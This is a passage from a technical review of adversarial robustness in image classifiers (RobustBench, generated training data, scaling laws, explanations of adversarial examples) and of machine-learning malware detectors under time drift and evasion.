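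AutoAttack can also miss errors, especially in networks with unusual components. RobustBench therefore also reports a "best known" robust accuracy, which accounts for stronger attacks on particular models. On this measure, one network with a layer based on differential equations fell from 71.3% to 64.2%. At the top of the leaderboard, MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features, reached 75.3% under AutoAttack but only 73.1% under an attack adapted to it.

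The best result on RobustBench is 73.71%, from a network that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists that network first. Bunzel instead calls the MeanSparse model the most robust, based on its AutoAttack score. AutoAttack remains the standard test, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

### Generated images

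The creators of the Tiny Images collection withdrew it over offensive pictures. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi et al., 2021) replaced it with images from DDPM, a diffusion model, which produces a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang et al., 2023) later used EDM, a newer diffusion model. All the networks in the table have the WideResNet-70-16 architecture.

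| Additional training images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Real, from Tiny Images | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| DDPM, 1 million | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| DDPM, 100 million | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| EDM, 1 million | 92.0% | 65.5% |
| EDM, 5 million | 92.6% | 67.9% |
| EDM, 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |

A million EDM images improved robustness almost as much as 100 million from DDPM. EDM's images are closer to CIFAR-10 by FID, which compares two sets of image embeddings, though people can't see a difference between the two generators' images. Selection may also have helped, since Wang and colleagues generated five million images and kept the million that an ordinary classifier scored highest.

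The networks trained on the most images also trained for longer, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the number of images. But longer training on CIFAR-10 alone wouldn't have given the same gains, because adversarially trained networks usually begin to lose robust accuracy on test images while still improving on the training images. Wang and colleagues found that EDM images eliminated this problem, which made the additional training worthwhile.

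### New coverage or filled gaps?

Both generators had learned only from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so their output contains no information from outside that set except the assumptions about images built into their design. This makes it puzzling that the output could help so much. The explanation depends on whether the generated images lie in new regions or between existing examples.

Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 images from each generator and used embeddings to find each image's nearest neighbour among CIFAR-10's training images, its test images and the other generated images. If a generator sampled perfectly from the training distribution, the nearest neighbour would be equally likely to come from any of the three sets.

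| Source of images | Nearest to a training image | Nearest to a test image | Nearest to another image from the same source | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blends of two training images (mixup) | 90.3% | 3.9% | 5.8% | not reported |
| Blurry images from a simple Gaussian model | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 55.4% |
| BigGAN | 15.0% | 14.8% | 70.2% | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 44.7% | 58.2% |
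| DDPM | 29.3% | 29.2% | 41.5% | 60.7% |

The robust accuracies are for a smaller network, WideResNet-28-10, which reaches 54.4% robust accuracy without additional images. Blends of training images stay close to the originals, and earlier work found that they didn't improve robust accuracy. DDPM images are as close to the test images as to the training images, so DDPM doesn't merely copy the training images.

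However, the test images come from the same source as the training images. DDPM fills gaps between examples within the training distribution $P$, which raises coverage when the deployment distribution is also $P$. But there is no reason to expect a generator to produce sketches or satellite pictures if it wasn't trained on any. The results in *OODRobustBench* fit this account, since extra data, real or synthetic, improved robust accuracy under shift by little more than would be expected from in-distribution robustness.

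Filling gaps helps because an ordinary network can already label most images correctly. The network that Gowal and colleagues used to label the DDPM images was 95.7% accurate on the test set, although it had also trained on only the 50,000 originals. A robust network needs more places where training forces the label to stay the same under attack, and each generated image provides one. Even when the labelling network was only 74.5% accurate, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with the images it labelled reached a robust accuracy of 59.8%, compared with 57.1% without additional images.

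Gowal and colleagues also give conditions under which generated data would be as good as real data. The labelling network must label every realistic image correctly, the generator must not produce adversarial examples against that network, and every region of realistic images must have some chance of appearing. For a robust network with unlimited capacity, these conditions would be enough even if the generator rarely produced realistic images. This may explain why the blurry images help at all, though the gain is only 0.9 points.

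One experiment tested the effect of coverage directly by treating BigGAN's images as the real distribution. The training data was always 99% blurry images, and the remaining 1% contained BigGAN images from zero to ten classes. Robust accuracy on new BigGAN images rose as more classes were included. Larger networks benefited more, and with all ten classes the largest scored 17.4 points higher than the smallest. Rare examples can therefore be useful if a network has enough capacity to learn from them.

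A generator trained on extra data can do more than fill gaps in the classifier's training set. On TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, robust accuracy was 21.6% without generated images. Wang and colleagues raised it to 23.4% with a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet, and to 31.3% with a million from a generator trained on all of ImageNet. The second generator was trained on many more pictures of the same classes, possibly including some of the test images.

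### Scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to predict what still more images and larger networks would achieve. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, using seven generator settings of different quality. For a given quality, they modelled the loss on test images as

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The constants $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the formula to the results. The remaining loss, $E$, is what even an unlimited network with unlimited images would have, and both $E$ and $B$ depend on image quality. For images from one of the best generators, $E$ was 0.56, and for a hypothetical perfect generator it was 0.48. A loss of 0.48 corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%, the ceiling they predict for CIFAR-10.

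The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and data. Wang and colleagues' best network was too large for the number of images it was trained on. With the same computation, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.6% by training on more images, compared with the larger network's 70.7%. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained their record network on 500 million samples, which included 300 million different synthetic images. A smaller network trained only on synthetic images reached 71.7%, so images from a generator trained on real images can replace the real ones entirely.

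To test the predicted ceiling, three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled the record network. They labelled the attacked versions first and the originals afterwards. Their average accuracy was about 64% on the attacked versions and 25 points higher on the originals. Assuming they would also have correctly labelled the 7,371 images the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, very close to the ceiling. GPT-4, which labelled the same attacked images, would score 85.3% by the same calculation.

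The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of these four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of them, the network and most of the people assigned the image to the same wrong class, so the attack had apparently made it look like something else. Excluding the invalid images raises the record network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

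The closeness of 90.5% to the predicted ceiling is weaker evidence than it seems, because only three people were tested and all of them worked on the study. The attack was also designed to fool the network, not them, so 90.5% isn't a human robust accuracy in the sense used for networks. An attack designed against a particular person might fool that person more often. Still, there is good evidence that invalid images exist, and they limit what any score on this benchmark can mean.

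### Small returns on computation

The case for scaling is that it has worked so far. Most of the improvement from Mądry and colleagues' 44.0% to 73.7% came with larger networks and more images, and no one has needed a fundamentally different kind of training. But by Bartoldson and colleagues' formula for training computation, their record network used roughly seven times as much as Wang and colleagues' best network, for a gain of three points. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over $10^{21}$ for the record network. Performing $10^{30}$ operations would take 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024 about 3,000 years.

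Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, reached a similar conclusion from 320 networks. They took the most robust network at each level of computation and found that

$$\text{robust accuracy}\approx 50.9\times(\text{computation})^{0.01}.$$

Ten times as much computation multiplies robust accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Going from 73.7% to 90% would take about 500 million times as much computation, not far from Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the exponent is rounded to one digit. At 0.015 the factor would be less than a million, and at 0.005 it would be more than $10^{17}$.

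Debenedetti and colleagues also used their additional computation differently, for larger networks, longer training and stronger attacks during training, and they trained no network on more than a million generated images. Their best network reached only 60.1%. They also couldn't reproduce one of Gowal and colleagues' results, getting 59.9% where the original paper reports 63.6%, so their training code may have been less effective at every scale. Networks trained with generated images improved faster with computation than those trained without them, which suggests that the exponent of 0.01 understates how much computation helps when the amount of data grows with it.

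Better generators may improve robustness more efficiently than more computation, since replacing DDPM with EDM had about the same effect as using a hundred times as many images. The gains from better generators are also limited, because the best ones already produce images close to CIFAR-10 by FID, and even a perfect generator would leave the predicted ceiling at 90%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes in a review of this work that extra images help less when their quality is low. It also cites research on language models in which larger models were more accurate but not consistently more robust.

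## Noise images that networks classify with confidence

Under attack, the most robust CIFAR-10 network still misclassifies about 26% of the test images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found that networks confidently assign classes to an enormous range of images that people see as noise. They trace adversarial failures to this range, which they believe is so large that every photograph lies close to an image the network would classify as a cat. If they are right, collecting more photographs may never be enough to prevent these failures, because almost all possible images are noise.

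### Sampling everything a network calls a cat

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all images to which the network gives that class with more than 90% confidence:

$$\{x\in[0,1]^{3072} : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}.$$

To sample from this set, they start with an image of random values. They change it in small steps, much as projected gradient descent does, but choose each step to increase $\log p(c\mid x)$, and stop once the confidence passes 90%. On CIFAR-10, they collected about a million images per class this way.

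They then measured how many dimensions the samples spread over. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

If the variance is equal in ten directions and zero in the rest, the ratio is 10. If it is 9 in one direction, 1 in another and zero in the rest, the ratio is only 1.2, because most of the variance is in one direction.

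| Network | Dimensions of the image space | Participation ratio, network's class | Participation ratio, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A different estimate, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 dimensions for the CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for natural images. CLIP has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues instead required a similarity of 0.6 between image and text, about twice the score of a real photograph of a cat. A prompt of random letters gave about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom".

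A million images of unaltered noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, so the figure of 3,060 mainly shows that the algorithm barely had to change the noise before the network classified it as a cat with high confidence. This is a striking failure, but it doesn't mean that the images classified this way fill the space. The network can't give two classes more than 90% confidence each for the same image, so the ten classes' high-confidence sets don't overlap, and on average each takes up at most a tenth of the volume.

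Even for a robust network, the set has all 3,072 dimensions in the strict mathematical sense. A network's output changes continuously, so any image above 90% confidence has a small region around it in which every image is also above 90%. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread out across directions. A ratio of 10 for natural images means that a few directions account for most of the variance, not that ten numbers can describe a photograph.

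### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues replace the perceptual manifold with a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a $D$-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac d6}-R\right\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The coordinates of two random points in the unit cube differ by 1/6 in expected square. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks therefore adds 1/6 to the squared distance. The other term is whatever distance remains in the ellipsoid's own dimensions after subtracting its radius.

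In the paper's example, the radii lie between 6 and 30, which makes $R$ about 19.3. A 10-dimensional ellipsoid is then at a squared distance of about 510, close to the 512 between two random points. For a 3,072-dimensional ellipsoid, the formula gives about 11, although the paper's text says about 50. The usual attack limit of 8/255 per pixel allows a squared distance of at most 3.0. The ellipsoid model therefore explains why a class gets closer as its dimension increases, but not why such small attacks succeed.

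Attacks on real photographs better support the idea that every class is nearby. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* reports attacks on classifiers of 30 kinds of food, aimed at either any wrong label or a particular one. On the most robust network for images of 64 × 64 pixels, reaching a particular label took on average 3.6 times the mean squared change needed to reach any wrong label, which is less than twice the distance. At 400 × 400 pixels the factor was 2.6.

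### Eighteen networks

If high dimension causes vulnerability, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. As robust accuracy rose, the participation ratio, a measure of dimension, fell to about 250 for the most robust networks. The squared distance from random noise to the manifold also rose with robust accuracy, from almost zero to about 600. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

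The samples also changed in appearance. For a network with 43% robust accuracy, the participation ratio ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000 depending on the class, and all the samples looked like noise. For a network with 71% robust accuracy, the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and the ratios for these classes were between 80 and 140. The recognisable images are unlikely to be an artefact, since the search started from noise and nothing in it favoured realistic images.

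The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because dimension and distance aren't independent measurements. Samples that have moved only a short way from random noise will still have the high participation ratio of noise. The 90% confidence threshold is also a problem, because it is much harder for a robust network to reach. Robust networks typically give 60–70% confidence to the test images they classify correctly, while standard networks often give at least 95%. Dividing all of a network's raw scores by a constant greater than 1 would lower its confidence without changing any label, so it could change the perceptual manifold while leaving robust accuracy the same.

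Adversarial training might also produce both robustness and lower dimension without either causing the other. None of the 18 networks had been trained to reduce the dimension directly. Training networks that way and then measuring their robust accuracy would be a much better test of whether lower dimension causes robustness.

### How many examples would cover the space?

Whatever the perceptual manifold's exact size, a simple count shows that no dataset could cover the whole space of images. Suppose a training image covers every image that differs from it by at most $r$ in each colour value. It then covers a cube with sides of at most $2r$, so covering the unit cube takes at least

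$$N\ge\left(\frac1{2r}\right)^{3072}$$

training images. Even with $r=0.25$, which lets every value differ by a quarter of the full range, this is $2^{3072}$, or about $10^{925}$. With $r=8/255$ it is about $10^{3694}$. The record network's 300 million images make no visible difference to either number.

Covering natural images may take far fewer images. If natural images form a set with $m$ dimensions and a width of about 1 in each, the count is roughly $(1/2r)^m$, or about a million for $m=20$ and $r=0.25$. The count depends heavily on both $m$ and $r$. Raising $m$ to 30 would increase it to about a billion, while keeping $m=20$ and reducing $r$ to 8/255 would increase it to about $10^{24}$. A large dataset could plausibly contain something broadly similar to most natural images, but not a near-copy of each.

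Measurements of volume support the same conclusion. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* reports the size of the smallest box, aligned with the principal directions, that holds all the images of a class. For 32 × 32 pixel food photographs, the average box filled about $e^{-0.82\times3072}$, or $10^{-1094}$, of the whole space. One training image at $r=0.25$ covers $10^{-925}$ of the space, which is more than the average box. Volume alone therefore doesn't rule out covering the class, though a long, thin box could still need many images. The boxes may also be too small, because the researchers made about 30,000 images per class by altering only 500 originals.

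### Errors on and off the set of natural images

The count is a reason to treat two kinds of error separately. Some errors occur on natural images, such as a photograph of an unusual dog that the network labels as a cat. Others occur on unnatural images, such as noise that the network labels as a cat, or a photograph with a faint pattern that no camera would produce. Coverage counts only deployment inputs, so even 100% coverage may provide no information about images that only an adversary would make.

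Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, prove that a classifier cannot make a confident mistake on any input if it classifies every valid input correctly and confidently and is unsure about everything else. Because its output is continuous, the classifier remains confident and correct in a small region around each valid input. Outside these regions, it is unsure by assumption.

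The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, but the proof shows the limits of data. More data helps with the first condition. The second condition requires the classifier to recognise unfamiliar inputs, and the covering count rules out teaching this by example for every kind of noise.

A classifier can fail the first condition even with abundant data. In an experiment that Gal and Smith discuss, Gilmer and others trained a network on 50 million points to distinguish two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. The network still misclassified some points that lay exactly on the spheres. Gal and Smith point out that a network designed to ignore rotation would need only one example from each sphere. Building the right symmetry into a network can therefore replace an enormous amount of data, though nobody can list all the symmetries of natural photographs.

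To study errors on images outside the data distribution, Gal and Smith generated digits from a model that let them calculate how probable each image was. When they attacked an ordinary network, the images became much less probable, though they still resembled the originals. They also tested a Bayesian network, which averages the predictions of many networks that fit the training data and becomes unsure where these disagree. An attack changed 14% of the Bayesian network's labels and 52% of the ordinary network's, while random noise of the same size changed 10% and 3%. With twice the perturbation limit, the attack changed 32% and 97%. Their averaging method doesn't scale well to large datasets, and an approximation that needed less computation left "holes" far from the data where the network was confident about meaningless images.

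### The data-sparsity hypothesis

*Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis* (Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues, 2022) attributes adversarial examples to gaps in the training data. A large network's decision boundaries can run through these gaps in many different places without changing test accuracy, and some of these boundaries pass very close to the training images. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks succeed more often on inputs far from the training data, which fits this account.

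If the hypothesis is right, filling the gaps should improve robustness, even with unlabelled points. Paknezhad and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to training images and penalising the network when its output changed quickly around the resulting points. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a projected gradient descent attack rose from 1.5% to 43.6%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 91.2% to 84.0%.

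This evidence supports the hypothesis less than it seems to. The penalty also applied around the original images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added points. By the paper's formula, the noise in each dimension has a standard deviation of three times the average distance between two images. Over 3,072 dimensions, a typical added point would then lie about 166 times that distance from its original, well beyond the gaps between photographs. The CIFAR-10 tests used only two gradient-based attacks, which can miss errors that AutoAttack would find. On MNIST, the same method raised accuracy under the stronger of the two attacks from almost zero to only 4%.

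### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give a very different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They think networks are vulnerable because the networks have learned real patterns in the data that people don't notice. With labels $y=\pm1$, a feature $f$ is useful if $y f(x)$ is positive on average, and fragile if this average becomes negative once an adversary makes the worst allowed change to each input. Ordinary training rewards useful features even if they are fragile.

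In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", the researchers took a picture of, for example, a dog, chose another class at random, such as cat, and altered the picture slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looks almost entirely mislabelled. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures was 63.3% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing would give 10%, so the tiny changes must have contained information about what real cats look like.

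A stricter version always moves a given class to the same wrong class, so everything a person can see in the picture points to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0% on the first and 33.4% on the stricter one.

Gaps in the data alone can't easily explain these results. If the attack had only exploited arbitrary behaviour where there was no data, the new network would have learned nothing about real photographs. The fragile-feature explanation also predicts that more ordinary data won't make an ordinary network robust, because fragile features stay useful however much data there is. Consistent with this, Carmon and colleagues found that adding 500,000 pictures without adversarial training left robust accuracy at zero. More data should help mainly when training also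 penalises fragile features, or when the data comes from a source in which those features no longer predict the label.

Changing the existing data can make a network somewhat more robust. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses, and ordinary training on these images gave some robustness. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, robust accuracy against changes of up to 3/255 was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% after training on the original images. Against changes of 8/255, however, it was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training.

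### Errors that belong to one network

Ilyas and colleagues allow for causes other than fragile features, and Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common those other causes are. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random seeds. An attack that also changes the copies' average output has probably altered a feature that all of them learned. If the average barely changes, the attack exploits a flaw specific to the attacked network, which they call an adversarial bug.

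The table shows the share of successful attacks that moved the copies' average output by less than a tenth of the usual distance between the two classes.

| Largest change per pixel | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
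| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

Bugs therefore matter most for weak attacks on standard networks. At the usual limit of 8/255, nearly all successful attacks on a standard network change shared features. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with attacks designed to fool only one network, accuracy on real images was 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. Small crops, rotations and colour changes restored the correct label in 86% of these attacks, whereas ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label 95% of the time.

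Under the data-sparsity hypothesis, we would expect bugs, which are errors specific to one network, because networks that agree on the data differ elsewhere depending on the random seed. More data, or training that smooths the network, should reduce them. Crawford and colleagues tested a smoothing method. At a perturbation size of 1/255, it cut the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%, but at 8/255 it gave no protection. Errors that networks share could also come from gaps in the data, because copies of one architecture may all extend beyond their data in the same wrong way.

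### Too many features in too few dimensions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause in how networks store features. A layer with $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ features at right angles to each other, but it can store more if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works well when few features are active at once, but an adversary can activate many together. If a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, raising each of the others by 0.1 raises the target by 0.5.

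Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an ImageNet network, they could only measure superposition indirectly, by how accurately a second network could break the internal activity down into separate features. The breakdown was more accurate for robust versions of ResNet18. Attacks also increased the average number of active features near the output from 126 to 351. They could not change superposition in ResNet18 to see whether robustness changed too, so how much superposition contributes to vulnerability in real networks is unknown.

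Gorton and Lewis explain the relabelling experiment by suggesting that attacks activate overlapping combinations of useful features, which a new network can learn from. The result is therefore consistent with both their account and that of Ilyas and colleagues. The two accounts differ more in the remedies they imply. If superposition is the main cause, extra data shouldn't help unless it changes how the network stores features. Data that adds many rare features might make a network of fixed size more vulnerable, while a larger network would have more room to keep them apart. Gorton and Lewis didn't test either prediction.

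### Larger images with the same content

High dimension could affect robustness even if natural images occupy only a tiny part of the input space. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* tests this by shrinking the same photographs to four sizes and training separate networks on each. On the food photographs, attacks on the most robust network reached 90% success with a mean squared change per colour value of 0.00032 at 64 × 64 pixels and 0.000057 at 400 × 400. The other two datasets showed similar trends.

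The total distance moved grew from about 2.0 to 5.2 because the larger image has 39 times as many pixels. But enlarging the smaller image together with its attack would have given a distance of about 12, so an attack on the larger image can be fainter for the same visible content.

Classes also took up a smaller share of the space as the images grew, so the proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable may not apply to these classes. But even if a robust classifier exists, ordinary training may not find it. The number of original photographs was the same at every size, so part of the rising vulnerability could come from having too little data for the larger images. In that case, adding photographs should help most at 400 × 400, whereas the difference between sizes should remain if the cause is the architecture or the features the network learns. The researchers didn't vary the number of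 photographs and did not identify the cause.

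## Malware detectors tested on later software

Researchers created the attacks in the image experiments, but malware detectors face people who write malware and change it when security products start to catch it. Legitimate software changes too, so a detector has to label files that differ from its training examples for several reasons.

### Learning from the future

Many detectors convert the contents of a program's file into a list of numbers and classify the list, without running the program. Drebin, a detector for Android apps, records which of a large set of features an app has, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. A linear classifier then adds up the weights of the features present. MaMaDroid, another Android detector, instead uses patterns in the calls between functions.

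Labels usually come from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. Researchers often count an app as malware if at least four products flag it and as benign if none do. They discard the apps in between, which probably makes the test easier than real use.

For years, researchers commonly split their files into training and test sets at random. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a random split can put a 2016 member of a family in the training set and a 2015 member in the test set. The detector's score then includes correct detections from a family it could not have been trained on in 2015.

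### Three rules for a realistic test

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, propose three rules to prevent such errors:

1. Every training file must be older than every test file.
2. The benign and malicious files in each test period must come from the same span of time. Otherwise a detector can score well by recognising old and new versions of Android.
3. The share of malware in the test set must match the share in use. Estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and Pendlebury and colleagues chose 10%.

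"TESSERACT: Eliminating Experimental Bias in Malware Classification across Space and Time" retested Drebin and MaMaDroid on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. In the time-ordered tests, the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. The scores below are F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged files that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious files that the detector flags).

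| Split | Malware share, training and test | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Random | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Time-ordered | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Time-ordered | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |

MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from a random split of a collection that was 86% malware. A high F1 is weak evidence that a detector works when most of the files are malware. If 90% of files are malicious, flagging every file gives a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95, about the same as both detectors achieved in the time-ordered test.

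Factors other than time order may explain part of the fall in the 10% rows. The time-ordered detectors trained on one year of apps, about half as many as in the random split, so some of the loss could come from having less data. MaMaDroid also rarely flagged apps as malware, and its recall was only 0.20. Retraining it on the same year, with benign apps removed until half the training set was malware, raised its F1 to 0.53 but increased false alarms from 274 to 4,160.

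To summarise performance over time, Pendlebury and colleagues use the area under time (AUT). If $s_k$ is the score in test period $k$ and there are $N$ periods,

$$\mathrm{AUT}=\frac{\tfrac12 s_1+s_2+\dots+s_{N-1}+\tfrac12 s_N}{N-1}.$$

Area under time (AUT) is the average of the monthly scores, with the first and last months given half weight. Over 24 months, the AUT for F1 was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network using Drebin's features. MaMaDroid therefore ranked last, although it would have ranked first by the published scores.

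In an extended version of the study, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) tested Drebin and the network on apps up to the end of 2018, and the network lost its lead. Over 48 months, Drebin's AUT was 0.50 and the network's was 0.49. Performance also varied widely during that time. Drebin scored about 0.75 for the first nine months and 0.31 at the start of the third year, recovered to 0.55 late in the fourth, and ended at 0.14.

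Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) object in *EXE-Bench* that AUT gives a month with few files as much weight as a month with many, so they weight each period by its number of files. This reduces the noise from small samples. But the number of files from each period may depend on how many the dataset's collectors happened to gather, so the weighted score isn't necessarily closer to what users would experience.

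### How the class ratio changes precision

The third rule matters because precision depends on how common malware is, even if the detector treats each kind of file exactly as before. For a malware share $\pi$, a detection rate $r$ and a false positive rate $a$ (the share of benign files that the detector flags),

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)a}.$$

Take a detector that catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of benign files, and give it 100,000 files.

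| Malware share | Malware caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |

When 1% of files are malware, more than half of the alarms are false. Restoring 98.9% precision without missing more malware would require a false positive rate of about 0.01%, a hundred times lower. This is the simplest form of label shift, and collecting more varied malware wouldn't fix it unless the new data also lowered the false positive rate.

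### EMBER2024 and the files that antivirus products missed

Newer datasets are designed to be split by time. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) contains 3.2 million files, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs, collected over 64 weeks in 2023 and 2024. The first 52 weeks are for training and the last 12 for testing. A standard detector made of decision trees caught 94.5% of the test malware at a false positive rate of 1%. The dataset was built so that half of its files are malicious, so precision on the test set is about 99%. By the formula above, precision would be 49% if malware made up 1% of files.

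Joyce and colleagues conclude that the detector withstands several weeks of drift, the gradual change in the files it has to classify. They also built a harder "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal detected at first, but that at least five detected in a rescan a month or more later. They scored the detector on these files mixed with the benign test files.

The area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test set to 0.572 on the challenge mixture. Part of this fall again comes from the class ratio, because malware made up half of the ordinary test set but only 2% of the challenge mixture. But the challenge files are also much harder for the detector. The chance that a random malicious file gets a lower score than a random benign one, which doesn't depend on the class ratio, rose about fifteenfold,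 from 0.3% to 4.6%.

The detector had less difficulty with unfamiliar malware families. Joyce and colleagues also tested it on 2,709 files from 75 families absent from the training set. The area under the precision–recall curve was 0.90, even though malware made up less than 1% of the test mixture. A new family may share many features with older ones, so counting the families missing from a training set is a poor way to measure its coverage.

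Age doesn't explain the difficulty of the challenge set either. *Trouble With Time* (Raff and Kapoor, 2026) reports that only 605 of the set's 4,868 Windows files first appeared after the training period. Joyce and colleagues had selected the files because dozens of products, some of which use machine learning, missed them. The selection doesn't show whether whoever wrote the files set out to evade detection or was just lucky.

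Raff and Kapoor also show how hard it is to follow the first rule. Windows programs carry a timestamp for when they were compiled, but it is often wrong, about as often in benign files as in malicious ones. Some legitimate build systems replace it so that the same code always produces an identical file. None of the models they trained could put files in a useful time order, so researchers still need the date on which a service such as VirusTotal first received each file. Even that date can be months late, so a test file that appears newer may be older than some of the training files.

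### Drift or evasion?

A time-ordered test measures ordinary change and deliberate evasion together. The two are hard to separate because malware authors watch the detectors. *Trident* (2026) cites a finding that malware authors often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools.

Kan and colleagues' results hint that the early change was mainly in the malware. For the first two years, Drebin's precision was stable while its recall fell, so the early loss was mostly missed malware, not false alarms on new legitimate apps. Evasion would produce this pattern, but so would new malware written by people who had never heard of Drebin.

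Ponte and colleagues measured the effects of drift and evasion separately. They trained 30 Windows detectors on files from 2017 or earlier, then tested them on held-out files from the same collection and on 125,921 files dated 2019 to 2022. For the evasion test, they altered programs from the original test set without breaking them, so drift did not affect the results.

| Detector | Files from the training period (F1) | Later files (F1) | Altered files (detection score) |
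|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on expert-designed features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn, a network reading the first 100 KB | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| NGramConv, a network reading the first 500 KB | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| MalConv, a network reading the first 2 MB | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| ResNet18, treating the file as an image | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

The detection score averages the detection rate over alterations of increasing size, so it isn't on the same scale as F1, but the rankings are still informative. NGramConv came second of the 30 on later files but was almost useless on altered ones, so a detector that copes with drift may still be easy to evade. The decision trees came first on both. BBDnn's good result may be partly accidental, since some of the added content lies beyond the part of the file it reads.

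Versions of BBDnn and MalConv with provable protection against small changes did worse on altered files than the originals, even though their test was easier. Attacking these versions directly took too much computation, so Ponte and colleagues reused alterations designed against other detectors.

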